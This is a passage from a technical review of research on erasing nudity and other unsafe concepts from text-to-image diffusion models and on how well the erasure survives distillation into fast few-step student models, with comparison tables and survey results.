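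Unified Concept Editing (UCE) requires no training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit the matrices W that translate the text encoder's output for the image network. They choose the new W that minimises

Σ_erase ‖ W c_i − W_old c_0 ‖² + Σ_keep ‖ W c_j − W_old c_j ‖²

The first sum makes each erased concept c_i produce the output that an empty prompt c_0 used to produce. The second keeps the outputs for a list of other concepts c_j as they were. Matrix algebra gives the exact minimum, so the edit takes less than a minute. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) refines the method by allowing only changes that leave the preserved concepts' outputs almost untouched.

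Ziv and Sharif also tested EraseAnything, which was designed for flow-matching models such as FLUX. It trains an adapter instead of editing the model directly. Its extended version, *EraseAnything++* (2026), describes the erasure loss as a combination of ESD and a penalty on the network's attention to the concept's name. According to *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), a separate level of training preserves unrelated concepts.

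A model can stop drawing a concept on request and still retain much of the information needed to draw it. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) erased ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. With ordinary prompts, a classifier recognised the erased concept in 1 percent of images after the erasure method ESD and 4 percent after another, UCE. When the original model carried out the first 10 of 50 steps and the erased model finished the image, the figures rose to 37 and 62 percent. A harsher method, which trained the model directly against the concept, kept the figure at 3 percent, but the classifier recognised only 52 percent of unrelated concepts, compared with 70 percent after ESD and 75 percent after UCE.

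Gandikota and Bau restored variety to a few-step student by letting the teacher take the first step. If a developer did this with an erased student and an unedited teacher, the erased concept might return, although nobody has tested that combination on nudity.

### Erasing before or after distillation

A developer can combine concept erasure and distillation in three ways. The first is to erase the concept from the teacher and then distil the result, which requires access to the teacher and a new distillation run for every concept. The second is to erase the concept from the finished student, which requires only the student. The third is to train an erasure adapter on the teacher and load it onto the student, which requires the two models to have the same architecture. Gandikota and Bau transferred adapters for harmless attributes this way.

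Ziv and Sharif compared these options using EraseAnything, because it trains an adapter. They tried all three with FLUX Dev and its student FLUX SCFM. For SD3.5 Large and Turbo, they left out erasure before distillation because adversarial distillation takes too much compute. None of the students was as safe as the erased teacher, but loading the teacher's adapter onto the student came closest.

Only the run that erased the teacher before distilling it tests whether erasure survives distillation, and it covered one method on one pair of models. The erasure partly survived. The student was less safe than the erased teacher, so something in the distillation or in the student's settings weakened the effect. One plausible cause is the distillation data. Ziv and Sharif had removed explicit images from the data for their main FLUX student. If they used the same data here, training would rarely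 have tested the student's response to requests for nudity, and so would have done little to preserve the erasure as the weights changed. Friedrich and colleagues similarly found that their models became less safe after fine-tuning on entirely safe images. The student's higher guidance scale, 5 compared with the teacher's 3.5, could also have contributed.

An erasure adapter trained on the teacher still works on the student, which suggests that students are not inherently resistant to erasure. Applying the same method directly to the student produces a worse edit.

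### How much nudity each method removes

Someone who has only the released model can only erase the concept from the finished student, and Ziv and Sharif tested this approach most thoroughly. They tuned the strength and learning rate of the older methods separately for each model, so the results are not due to settings borrowed from full-step models. The table shows how often NudeNet flagged outputs as unsafe on the 1,000 sexual prompts, with the percentage reduction from the same model's rate before erasure in brackets.

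| Method | SD3.5 Large (teacher) | SD3.5 Turbo (student) | FLUX Dev (teacher) | FLUX SCFM (student) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 32.3% | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| ESD | 8.2% (66%) | 15.0% (53%) | 5.7% (78%) | 8.4% (74%) |
| EraseAnything | 14.8% (39%) | 29.9% (7%) | 8.2% (68%) | 16.3% (50%) |
| UCE | 18.5% (24%) | 22.5% (30%) | 21.1% (18%) | 27.8% (15%) |
| SPEED | 22.4% (8%) | 28.9% (10%) | 22.8% (11%) | 30.8% (6%) |

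After erasure, the student produces nudity at a higher rate than its teacher in all eight comparisons, and Ziv and Sharif conclude that erasure is markedly less effective on students. The percentage reductions support this less consistently. EraseAnything removes a clearly smaller share of the nudity from students than from their teachers, especially from Turbo. ESD removes a somewhat smaller share from Turbo than from its teacher, but the difference between 78 and 74 percent in the FLUX pair is small enough to be due to chance. UCE and SPEED remove a slightly larger share from Turbo than from its teacher.

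After ESD, Turbo's nudity rate is 6.8 points higher than SD3.5 Large's, partly because Turbo started with a higher rate and partly because ESD removed a smaller share of its nudity. If ESD had removed the same share from Turbo as from SD3.5 Large, Turbo's rate would have fallen to 10.9 percent. The higher starting rate therefore accounts for 2.7 points of the gap, and weaker erasure accounts for 4.1. In the FLUX pair, the difference in starting rates accounts for 1.6 points of the 2.7-point gap.

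The Stable Diffusion safety checker gives a clearer result for ESD, which worked less well on the students than on their teachers. ESD reduced the number of images flagged as unsafe by 28 percent for SD3.5 Large but 14 percent for Turbo, and by 47 percent for FLUX Dev but 35 percent for its student. The checker does not confirm that UCE works better on Turbo than on SD3.5 Large, since UCE reduced flagged images by 13 percent for Turbo and 14 percent for SD3.5 Large. On both detectors, UCE works about equally well on teachers and students.

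Generating several images per prompt undoes much of the benefit of erasure. After ESD, NudeNet still flagged at least one of five images for 37 percent of prompts with Turbo and 26 percent with the FLUX student, compared with 27 and 21 percent for their respective teachers.

ESD and EraseAnything were less effective at erasing concepts from FLUX Schnell than from FLUX SCFM. ESD lowered Schnell's rate by 24 percent, from 23.5 to 17.9 percent, and EraseAnything lowered it by 32 percent. Because Schnell's teacher is undisclosed, these figures can't show how distillation affected the model.

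Using fewer sampling steps can weaken erasure even without distillation. When Ziv and Sharif cut FLUX Dev from 50 steps to 16 after applying EraseAnything, its unsafe rate rose from 8.2 to 10.0 percent, a relative increase of 23 percent, compared with 10 percent for the unerased model. The unsafe rate for SD3.5 Large with ESD rose less, from 8.2 to 8.6 percent.

Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in an older family of models. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, they applied the erasure methods ESD and UCE to SDXL and its four-step student, SDXL-Turbo, and used a classifier to detect nudity. After ESD, 38 percent of SDXL's images contained nudity, compared with 75 percent of SDXL-Turbo's. After UCE, the figures were 48 and 69 percent. Without erasure, SDXL-Turbo's figure was 88 percent.

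Xiahou and colleagues do not give SDXL's rate without erasure, so its proportional reduction cannot be compared with the student's. The edits may also have differed in strength. UCE changed SDXL's images of unrelated subjects far more than the student's. Measured against the original model's images, the FID was 139 for SDXL and 37 for the student, although some of that difference may come from using one image per prompt for SDXL and five for the student. ESD barely altered the student in a one-step test, leaving its nudity rate at 93 percent and its other images almost identical. Xiahou and colleagues suggest that ESD works poorly on the student because it normally acts across dozens of steps and the student has only one to four.

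### Why erasure loses effect

Ziv and Sharif found no consistent conflict between the weight changes needed for distillation and those needed for concept erasure. While distilling SD3.5 Large and FLUX Dev by shortcut consistency, they calculated the gradients of the distillation loss and the ESD erasure loss at regular intervals, using the same weights for both. Gradients pointing in opposite directions would have a cosine similarity near −1. The average similarity was between −0.016 and 0.011, which is nearly perpendicular, though individual values varied more widely.

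This shows that the two goals do not simply oppose each other, at least early in distillation. The measurement covered only the first eighth of distillation and did not include the adversarial method that produced Turbo. Because the gradients are perpendicular, one small step for speed leaves the erasure loss about the same, but thousands of steps could still undo an erasure.

Ziv and Sharif next measured how strongly each model reacts to small disturbances. They added noise to 500 real images, nudged each noisy latent z by a small random amount e, and recorded the largest value of

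‖ v(z + e) − v(z) ‖ / ‖ e ‖

They repeated the test with small random changes to the weights. The table shows the median of the few-step model's sensitivity divided by the full-step model's.

| Models compared | Change to the latent | Change to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Turbo and SD3.5 Large | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| FLUX Schnell and FLUX Dev | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| FLUX SCFM and FLUX Dev | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Few-step models were most sensitive to random disturbances where the noise was heaviest, while full-step models were least sensitive there. This is expected because a few-step model has to settle on a layout almost at once, while a full-step model can start from something close to an average of many images. An erasure edit small enough to be harmless in the teacher could therefore disrupt the student. However, erasure edits are not random, so the result may not apply to them.

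For their third measurement, Ziv and Sharif calculated the concept direction that ESD reverses, for "nudity", at 1,000 combinations of image and noise level. The cosine similarity between Turbo's direction and its teacher's averaged 0.30. It was 0.07 between Schnell and FLUX Dev, so their directions were almost unrelated, and 0.64 between FLUX SCFM and its teacher. The directions were also longer in all three few-step models than in their teachers, with the largest increase in Schnell, where they were two to five times as long.

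Baked-in guidance explains the extra length well. If a student's prediction for a prompt reproduces the teacher's guided prediction, and its prediction for an empty prompt stays the same, its concept direction is

δ_student = ω · δ_teacher

FLUX Dev fits this, since its direction lengthened almost in proportion to the guidance scale.

But the formula predicts that the direction will lengthen without rotating. Raising FLUX Dev's scale from 1 to 3.5 increased the similarity between its direction and Schnell's only slightly, from 0.055 to 0.068. The rotation must therefore have another cause, probably the empty-prompt prediction, which some distillation methods never train directly. The concept direction is the difference between two much larger predictions. In FLUX Dev at a scale of 1, the direction has a length of about 18 and each prediction has a length of about 700, so a change of a few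 percent in either prediction can turn the direction completely.

It is also unclear how much harm the extra length does. Ziv and Sharif tried to avoid the extra length by training EraseAnything at a guidance scale of 1 and then running the erased models at their usual scales. This made erasure worse, raising the unsafe rate from 8.2 to 13.8 percent in FLUX Dev and from 16.3 to 26.3 percent in its student. The mismatch between the training scale and the scales used to run the models may have outweighed any benefit, but the result does not support the idea that erasure fails because the direction is long.

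The differences between methods give some support to the idea that the rotated concept direction is one cause of weaker erasure. ESD and EraseAnything rely on that direction, and both are less effective on Turbo. UCE and SPEED do not use it, and they remove similar shares of nudity from teachers and students. However, they remove so little from any model that distillation could not reduce their effect much. Sensitivity alone predicts the results less well. Schnell is more sensitive than Turbo, yet EraseAnything removed 32 percent of Schnell's nudity and only 7 percent of Turbo's.

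Ziv and Sharif describe these experiments as "diagnostic rather than a complete causal account". None of the experiments changes just one property of a student, such as the angle of its concept direction, and then measures whether erasure improves.

### DICE, a method for students

Ziv and Sharif used the diagnosis to design Distillation-Integrated Concept Erasure (DICE). Despite its name, it works on a finished student and doesn't need the teacher or a new distillation run. It trains an adapter on the student's attention layers with the loss

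L_DICE = L_ESD + λ₁ · L_attn + λ₂ · L_gen

L_ESD is the standard erasure loss. L_attn comes from EraseAnything and measures how much attention the network pays to the word "nude". It does not depend on the distorted concept direction, so it provides a second way to suppress the concept. L_gen keeps the edited student close to the original student:

L_gen = ‖ v(z, c, t) − v*(z, c, t) ‖²

The alternative to L_gen would be the ordinary flow-matching loss, which compares the prediction with the true path from image to noise. A student did not learn to follow that path exactly, so the ordinary loss would immediately start changing its few-step behaviour. L_gen starts at zero and grows only as the edit changes the student.

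As the paper writes it, L_gen uses the same nudity prompt as L_ESD, so the two pull against each other. Ignoring the attention term, the prediction that minimises their sum at η = 1 is

v*(z, ∅, t) + (λ₂ − 1)/(λ₂ + 1) · δ

where δ is the frozen student's concept direction. The edited student therefore moves away from nudity only if λ₂ is below 1, and a larger λ₂ leaves more of the original response in place.

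DICE also makes the noisy training images differently. ESD takes them from the model's own sampling path, but for a student that generates an image in one to four steps, most of that path is at high noise, where the student is most sensitive. In DICE, the frozen student generates a complete image of the concept, and fresh noise is then mixed in at a level drawn uniformly from the whole range. Training takes 100 steps, or about five minutes on one data-centre GPU.

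| Student | NudeNet, no erasure | NudeNet, best earlier method | NudeNet, DICE | Safety checker, no erasure | Safety checker, DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Turbo | 32.3% | 15.0% (ESD) | 3.2% | 66.5% | 43.1% |
| FLUX Schnell | 23.5% | 16.1% (EraseAnything) | 4.6% | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| FLUX SCFM | 32.8% | 8.4% (ESD) | 5.3% | 70.7% | 42.2% |

DICE removed 90 percent of Turbo's nudity, 81 percent of Schnell's and 84 percent of FLUX SCFM's, as counted by NudeNet. The safety checker's flags fell by only 35 to 52 percent. The checker judges the whole image, not only exposed body parts, so some of the remaining flags may be for clothed but sexualised figures. With five attempts per prompt, NudeNet flagged at least one image for 12 to 19 percent of prompts.

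The improvement over ESD was smallest for FLUX SCFM. On the milder I2P prompts, that student had almost the same rate with both methods, about 1.8 percent. This fits the diagnosis, because FLUX SCFM was the least altered of the three students and had the least distortion to correct.

DICE also reduced the rate of violence, as measured by Q16, from 56.4 to 22.2 percent for Turbo, 59.7 to 31.7 percent for Schnell and 59.7 to 37.8 percent for FLUX SCFM. Ziv and Sharif report no results for erasing violence from the teachers, so it is unknown whether violence is also harder to erase after distillation.

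Erasure reduced image quality modestly at four steps. Turbo's HPSv2 preference score fell from 0.287 to 0.283, which is still a slightly larger drop than the one between SD3.5 Large and Turbo before any erasure. At one step, Turbo's score fell more, from 0.255 to 0.243. The scores of the two FLUX students fell by less than 0.003 at four steps. Images also matched ordinary captions slightly less well, although FID improved for all three students.

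The researchers replaced the changes one at a time to find out which mattered. Replacing L_gen with the ordinary flow-matching loss raised Turbo's unsafe rate from 3.2 to 12.5 percent and Schnell's from 4.6 to 10.3 percent, so L_gen helped erasure as well as quality. Training on pictures from the student's own sampling path raised Schnell's rate to 8.0 percent but lowered Turbo's to 2.7 and FLUX SCFM's to 1.3, while visibly damaging the images. The lower rates may partly reflect that damage, since NudeNet cannot detect body parts that a picture no longer shows clearly.

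DICE resisted prompts designed to get around it better than the other methods in every test, but it does not reliably stop people who search for such prompts. The programme committee that reviewed the paper asked for comparisons with newer erasure methods built for flow-matching models, of which *FlowErase-OPD* is one.

Ziv and Sharif tested DICE only on few-step models, so their results don't show whether it works because it suits students or because it is a stronger method for any model. Xiahou and colleagues tested their own method on both a teacher, SDXL, and its student, SDXL-Turbo. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find the features most associated with nudity. They then retrained one block of the image network to reverse those features, without using the concept direction. Nudity remained in 0.8 percent of SDXL's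 images and 2.4 percent of SDXL-Turbo's at four steps. The method erased nudity almost as completely from the student as from the teacher, though it sometimes removed the whole person from the picture.

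## Distillation designed to remove harmful content

A student learns to match the targets its developer sets, so for harmful prompts the developer can replace the teacher's usual response with a harmless one and leave the other targets alone. Researchers have done this to erase a concept from an existing model, to train a fast student that never learns the concept, and to merge several models with erased concepts into one. All three approaches greatly reduced nudity on ordinary tests, but the evidence that they removed the models' ability to produce it is much weaker.

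### Safe self-distillation

In the method of Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a model learns to respond to an unwanted concept as if the prompt were empty. They used Stable Diffusion, which predicts noise, written ε, and minimised

L = ‖ ε(z_t, c, t) − sg[ ε(z_t, ∅, t) ] ‖²

Here c is the name of the concept, z_t is a partly noisy image and ∅ is the empty prompt. sg means that training treats the second prediction as a fixed target for the first. This is the ESD erasure loss with η = 0, except that the target comes from the model being trained rather than from a frozen copy.

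Once the model's prediction for a nudity prompt equals its prediction for an empty prompt, classifier-free guidance has no difference to extrapolate, so a higher guidance scale cannot bring nudity back through that prompt. But the model will still produce nudity as often as it does for an empty prompt, and that rate may not be zero.

The teacher in this method is a running average of the student's weights. After each training step, its new weights are a mix of 99.9 percent its old weights and 0.1 percent the student's. The teacher generates the noisy images used for training, so the method needs no image dataset. The student loses the concept within about 500 training steps, but its images tend to deteriorate. The teacher changes more slowly and keeps more detail. It becomes the finished model, which still needs the usual number of sampling steps, unlike a model made by few-step distillation.

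Kim, Jung and colleagues generated 5,000 images from prompts such as "Japan body" for 50 countries and checked them with NudeNet. They also ran Q16 on images from the I2P prompts. They tested each method twice, first targeting only nudity and then targeting 20 harmful concepts.

| Method | Nudity, one target | Nudity, 20 concepts | Harmful on I2P, 20 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 74.2% | 74.2% | 24.4% |
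| ESD | 14.3% | 47.4% | 13.0% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 4.3% | 56.8% | 5.2% |
| Safe self-distillation | 1.7% | 12.6% | 5.0% |

Safe Latent Diffusion steers each image away from the listed concepts during sampling, without retraining. It almost matched self-distillation on the I2P prompts, so self-distillation's main advantage was on nudity.

Every method removed less nudity when the list of concepts to remove was longer. Kim, Jung and colleagues suggest that methods which push the model away from several concepts at once can push in directions that cancel out. Their method makes each training picture from one concept, then trains the model to ignore a prompt containing all 20. Even with this method, about seven times as much nudity remained as when nudity was the only target. Images also matched ordinary captions less well, with the score falling from 0.277 before training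 to 0.267 after removing one concept and 0.256 after removing 20.

The method also depends on finding keywords that describe the content it should remove. A later version, *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024), replaces these keywords with artificial words learned from human feedback.

### Score Forgetting Distillation

Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Score Forgetting Distillation*, combined forgetting with distillation into a one-step student. Their method uses the same frozen teacher, student and critic as distribution matching. For two prompts a and b, the loss is

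L(a, b) = average of w · ‖ s_teacher(z, a) − s_critic(z, b) ‖²

where z is a picture that the student made from prompt b, with noise added, and w is a weight that depends on the noise level.

For an ordinary prompt r, both scores use the same prompt. This distillation loss, L(r, r), trains the student to copy the teacher. For an unwanted prompt f, the teacher's score is for a safe prompt o instead. This forgetting loss, L(o, f), trains the student to answer the unwanted prompt as the teacher would answer the safe one. The total is

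λ · L(r, r) + μ · L(o, f)

where λ and μ set the balance between copying and forgetting. If training succeeded perfectly, the student's unsafe rate on f would equal the teacher's rate on o. The safe prompt therefore has to be one on which the teacher is actually safe.

Training alternates between the critic and the student. The critic learns to remove noise from images the student generates from both kinds of prompt, which gives it an estimate of the student's current scores. The student then generates new images and is trained to reduce the total loss, using scores from the teacher and the updated critic. The process requires the teacher's weights but no real images and no finished images from the teacher.

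Chen and colleagues first taught a CIFAR-10 student to draw cars when asked for aeroplanes. A classifier failed to recognise an aeroplane in 99.6 percent of the student's images. The student's FID for the other nine classes was 5.35 (lower is better), compared with 7.94 for a 1,000-step model retrained without aeroplanes and 12.68 for one edited with ESD. A student trained with a loss based on reverse KL, the divergence used in standard distribution matching, forgot aeroplanes to almost the same degree but had a worse FID of 6.99.

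Forgetting after distillation, rather than during it, took only about 1,500 further steps to reach 99.5 percent forgetting with an FID of 5.73, but quality became unstable with longer training. Distilling and forgetting together gave the better final result. The two-stage version suits a developer who already has a distilled student model and needs to remove something quickly.

To remove nudity, they used the two-stage version on a one-step student of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The unwanted prompts paired 12 words for people with 27 sexual keywords. The safe target was the teacher's score for the same prompt, guided away from all 27 keywords. The keywords included "bikini" and "swimsuit", so the method also targeted some harmless pictures.

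| Model | I2P images flagged | Text-match score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 28.5% | 31.93 |
| One-step student, ordinary distillation | 26.9% | 31.23 |
| One-step student, distilled with guidance away from the keywords | 21.0% | 31.22 |
| ESD | 16.9% | 30.15 |
| One-step student, Score Forgetting Distillation | 11.0% | 30.25 |

The forgetting stage cut the student's unsafe rate by 59 percent. It also lowered the text-match score by about one point, somewhat more than the gap between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the ordinary student. The ordinary student's unsafe rate was slightly lower than version 1.4's, which is not good evidence that distillation reduces harmful content, because that student's teacher was version 1.5.

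These rates combine NudeNet with Q16, so they include violence and other disturbing content. NudeNet detected exposed breasts, buttocks, genitals or anuses 364 times in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 43 times in those from ESD and 22 times in those from the student after forgetting. Chen and colleagues don't give this count for the student before forgetting.

### Learning from several erased teachers

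*FlowErase-OPD*, released in August 2026, trained one student to imitate 12 teachers, each with a different concept erased. The concepts were nudity, Van Gogh's style and ten objects. Each teacher was a version of FLUX Schnell that had been trained by reinforcement learning to erase its concept. For nudity, the training rewarded images that a detector classified as safe and that still matched their prompts. The student was an adapter on the same base model.

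The training is on-policy, meaning that the student learns from the pictures it is currently making. It starts from noise and follows its own path through all 12 sampling steps. At each point, training compares the student's next step with the step the relevant teacher would take from there:

L = average over the student's paths of Σ ½ ‖ μ_student(x_t) − μ_teacher(x_t) ‖²

where μ is the point that a model would move to next. Consistency distillation usually starts from real images with noise added, so a student that strays during sampling can reach points that training never covered. On-policy training includes those points, and the teacher shows how to continue safely from them. The student does not become faster, because it takes as many steps as its teachers.

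A thirteenth teacher, the unedited FLUX Schnell, supplies the targets for ordinary captions. It is meant to keep the student from losing unrelated abilities, but it also undid part of the erasure. With the 12 erased teachers alone, 11.3 percent of the original nudity remained. Adding the unedited teacher raised this to 32.6 percent, probably because many ordinary captions describe people. The researchers then adjusted the mixture during training to give more time to concepts that were hard to erase, and the figure fell to 11.0 percent.

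On the I2P prompts, NudeNet detected 602 exposed body parts in images from FLUX Schnell and 66 in images from the student. More than half of the 602 were armpits, bellies and feet. The count for female breasts, buttocks and genitals alone fell from 207 to 32. The published total for the nudity teacher is 53, but its counts for individual body parts add up to 68, so it is unclear whether the student was slightly worse than that teacher or about as good.

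The student was much better than a model trained by reinforcement learning to erase all 12 concepts at once. That model produced 168 exposed body parts and had an FID of 64.7, compared with 21.1 for the student. A separate test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 used ESD to create the erased teachers. The nudity teacher produced 357 exposed parts, down from 621, and its student produced 356, so the student inherited both the reduction in nudity and the nudity that remained.

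Recognition of the ten objects fell to 0.62 percent of its original level, but the paper's best figures for nudity and objects seem to come from different stages of training. After 1,000 epochs, 11.0 percent of nudity and 5.2 percent of object recognition remained. After 4,000 epochs, the figures were 12.8 and 0.62 percent.

### What a developer needs

| Method | Unwanted content | Models needed | Training material | Sampling steps afterwards |
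|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe self-distillation | List of words | The model to be edited | Made by the model | Unchanged |
| Score Forgetting Distillation | Unsafe prompts, each with a safe substitute | Teacher, student and critic | Made by the student | One |
| *FlowErase-OPD* | Prompts for each concept | One erased teacher per concept, plus the original | Made by the student, using ordinary captions as well | Unchanged |

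Only Score Forgetting Distillation makes a slow model fast while removing content. *FlowErase-OPD* needs the most preparation and lists heavy computation as a limitation. A developer with a finished student but no teacher could use a method designed for students, such as DICE. Safe self-distillation could also work in principle, although Kim, Jung and colleagues did not test it on a few-step model.

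*Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Patel, Fang and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to edit a student model after distillation. The method makes pairs of pictures with similar layouts, one unsafe and one safe, and measures how much the student's estimates of the final image differ between neighbouring noise levels. Consistency distillation reduces this difference for all its training images. This method reduces it for the safe picture and increases it for the unsafe one, while another loss term keeps the student close to its original behaviour on safe prompts.

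Editing distilled students to remove nudity sharply reduced NudeNet detections across six sets of prompts designed to elicit it. Detections fell from 876 to 6 for SD-Turbo, a student made by adversarial distillation, and from 3,120 to 130 for a consistency student. The editing took about 15 minutes of training on one graphics processor. Patel and colleagues cite 32 processor-hours for one consistency distillation and about 2,600 for one distribution-matching run. They report that editing the student worked about as well as erasing the concept from the teacher before distillation.

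### Whether the concept is gone

A model that produces few unsafe images on ordinary prompts may still be able to draw the concept. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tested erased models by letting an unedited model start the picture and by searching for an artificial word that would make the erased model draw the concept again. When they used that word, a classifier recognised the concept in 71 percent of images after UCE and 32 percent after ESD, although both methods had almost eliminated it on ordinary prompts. STEREO, a more aggressive method, reduced this to 6 percent, but it damaged unrelated concepts more, and the classifier recognised those in only 53 percent of images.

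Safe self-distillation redirects a concept's name to the empty prompt, much as UCE does, so it may have the same weakness. Score Forgetting Distillation clearly has it. When Chen and colleagues tested their student on 142 I2P prompts, 7 percent produced nudity, and 56 percent did after an automated attack altered the prompts. The student still resisted better than a model erased with ESD, for which the attack succeeded on 76 percent of prompts. Combining the student with a text encoder trained to resist such attacks reduced the attack's success rate from 56 to 7 percent. Much of that protection came from the encoder blocking the request before it reached the image network, which could still depict nudity.

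*FlowErase-OPD* reports stronger resistance to adversarial prompts, with between 1 and 12 percent of the original nudity remaining across six sets of prompts. But at least four of those sets were ready-made, which is an easier test than searching for prompts that defeat the particular student model.

Further training can also bring a concept back. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) found that concepts erased with ESD or UCE often returned after light fine-tuning. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), researchers used another method to erase cars from Stable Diffusion 1.4. After fine-tuning, the model produced a car when given the prompt "A photo of an airplane". Neither study tested the three methods described here. But all three start from the weights of a model that could depict the concept, so a developer should repeat the safety tests after any later fine-tuning or distillation.

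### Concepts nobody listed

These methods preserve a model's other abilities only as far as their training covers them. Most of the evidence that they do so comes from FID and text-match scores, which can miss important losses. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) retested safety methods by asking questions about the objects, colours, numbers and positions in each picture. One method had improved FID from 17.2 to 16.2, but its share of correct answers fell from 76.3 to 71.6 percent. Most of the methods tested alter the text encoder, so the loss may differ in size for distillation, but the scores can miss losses there too. *FlowErase-OPD* leaves a similar gap because it tested its student on the ten erased objects, but not on whether the student could still draw particular objects outside that list.

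The evidence has an even larger gap on harms that the distillation was not designed to remove. None of the three papers removes only nudity and then reports violence, hateful imagery and stereotypes separately. Removing nudity could reduce these other harms if they share features with it, or increase them as a side effect. Unsafe output rose in this way when Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on safe images. Researchers could test this by distilling two students from the same teacher, one with the forgetting term for nudity and one without, and comparing their rates for each of the other harms.

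## What surveys and developers report about released image and video models

Surveys of released generators cover far more models than the controlled comparisons do. They show that newer image generators produce unsafe content more often than older ones, but they rarely test a student alongside its own teacher, so they provide little evidence about the effect of distillation. None of the video safety studies described below compares students with teachers, and the developers of two recent video students published them without measuring their safety.

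### A survey of 17 image models

Friedrich and colleagues surveyed 17 open-weight image generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. They ran the same mostly adversarial prompts on every model and used LlavaGuard to judge the images. The share of images judged unsafe rose by about 6 percentage points a year, or roughly 20 points over the period. The rank correlation between release date and unsafe share was 0.58, where 1 would mean that every model was less safe than all its predecessors. With only 17 models, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. The real uncertainty is larger because several models come from the same developer and are not independent.

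The rise was steepest for hate and self-harm, while nudity stayed flat. Friedrich and colleagues think this is because developers filter sexual content out of their training data and pay less attention to other categories. More unsafe training data probably isn't the main cause of the rise, because hate and self-harm were the two categories with no significant link to unsafe training images in the controlled experiment. The pattern doesn't look like an effect of distillation either. Ziv and Sharif found more nudity in students than in their teachers, so the spread of distilled models should have increased nudity, though better filtering could have offset that increase.

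### Teachers and students in the survey

The survey includes several distilled models, but it plots each model's unsafe rate on a logarithmic scale without printing the number. Friedrich and colleagues sent the individual results to the models' providers before publication, so the developers have figures that are not public.

In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues labelled 18 models in the figure, including three sets of related models:

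- FLUX Dev and FLUX Schnell are not a known teacher and student.
- FLUX.2 dev and FLUX.2 klein differ in size. Klein comes in a few-step version and a full-step version called Base, and the label does not specify which one the researchers tested. The natural teacher for the few-step version is Base, not FLUX.2 dev.
- Z-Image Turbo is the few-step version of Z-Image, so these two are the likeliest teacher and student in the survey.

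The survey's trend over time would not show the effect of distillation even if the numbers were public. The figure orders models by release date and places Z-Image Turbo before Z-Image, so the student counts as the older model. All the few-step models also date from the second half of the period, so any effect of distillation is mixed with everything else that changed in those years. One older model is labeled "SD-NSFW". If it is a version of Stable Diffusion adapted for explicit images, as the name suggests, it would have raised the nudity rate at the start of the period and helped make the trend look flat.

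### Privacy and demographic balance in SDXL's students

In *T2ISafety*, Li and colleagues also tested SDXL and its distilled versions, SDXL-Turbo and SDXL-Lightning, for privacy and for the demographic balance of the people in the images.

The privacy test has 646 prompts, which ask for public figures, personal identity documents, or protected material such as well-known characters. The demographic test has 236 prompts that describe people in neutral terms. For each attribute, Li and colleagues compare the shares P of the n groups in the images with equal shares:

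D = 1 − H(P) / log n

H is the entropy, which is largest when all groups are equally common. D is 0 for a perfectly even mix and 1 if every image shows the same group.

| Measure | SDXL (teacher) | SDXL-Turbo | SDXL-Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate, harmful content overall | 17.4% | 48.9% | 38.3% |
| Unsafe rate, privacy | 32.8% | 48.3% | 42.1% |
| Imbalance, gender | 0.090 | 0.158 | 0.023 |
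| Imbalance, age | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.332 |
| Imbalance, race | 0.288 | 0.370 | 0.765 |

The demographic results support what Luo and colleagues found with *BIGbench*. All six differences between the students and SDXL go in the same direction as on *BIGbench*'s occupation prompts, although the two benchmarks use different prompts, labelling models and reference populations. Lightning's images were much less racially balanced than SDXL's. If one of the five racial groups dominated and the others were equally common, SDXL's score would correspond to that group appearing in about 64 percent of images, and Lightning's to about 92 percent.

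Both students amplify the privacy problem, but this is not evidence of memorisation, because an image of a recognisable politician or cartoon character need not be a copy of any training image.

SDXL's low privacy rate is doubtful, as is its low violence rate. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang and colleagues found that SDXL drew copyrighted cartoon characters on 94 percent of the relevant prompts, more than any of the other seven models they tested. The wording of the prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues reported that perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, averaged 2,613 for the prompts in *T2ISafety* and 86 for their own. If SDXL often failed to produce what unclear prompts described, it would have looked safer than it is.

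### Capability and other differences between models

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* shows why comparisons between unrelated models are hard to interpret, though it includes no teacher-student pair. Zhang and colleagues ordered their eight models by generative ability, using another paper's ranking. More capable models tended to produce more harmful content. The share of prompts that led to a harmful image, averaged over 14 categories, was 79 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 90 percent for HiDream, the highest-ranked model. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between ability and this average is 0.81.

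Explicit pornography is an exception, with a correlation of only about 0.1. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the weakest model on the list, yet it produced pornography on 98 percent of the relevant prompts, the highest share. PixArt, the next weakest, did so on 21 percent. For pornography, differences in training data or filtering probably matter more than ability, which fits the flat trend for nudity in the survey of 17 models. The correlation for the other categories may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers selected their prompts with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, both of which rank in the top five.

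Friedrich and colleagues likewise warn against reading their trend as evidence that developers have become careless. They suggest that, as with fine-tuning, greater capability can raise the unsafe rate even if safeguards are as good as before. Developers also prioritize preventing different kinds of content. One that concentrates on illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images and intimate images made without consent, may meet its own goal and still score badly on a test that counts weapons and gore.

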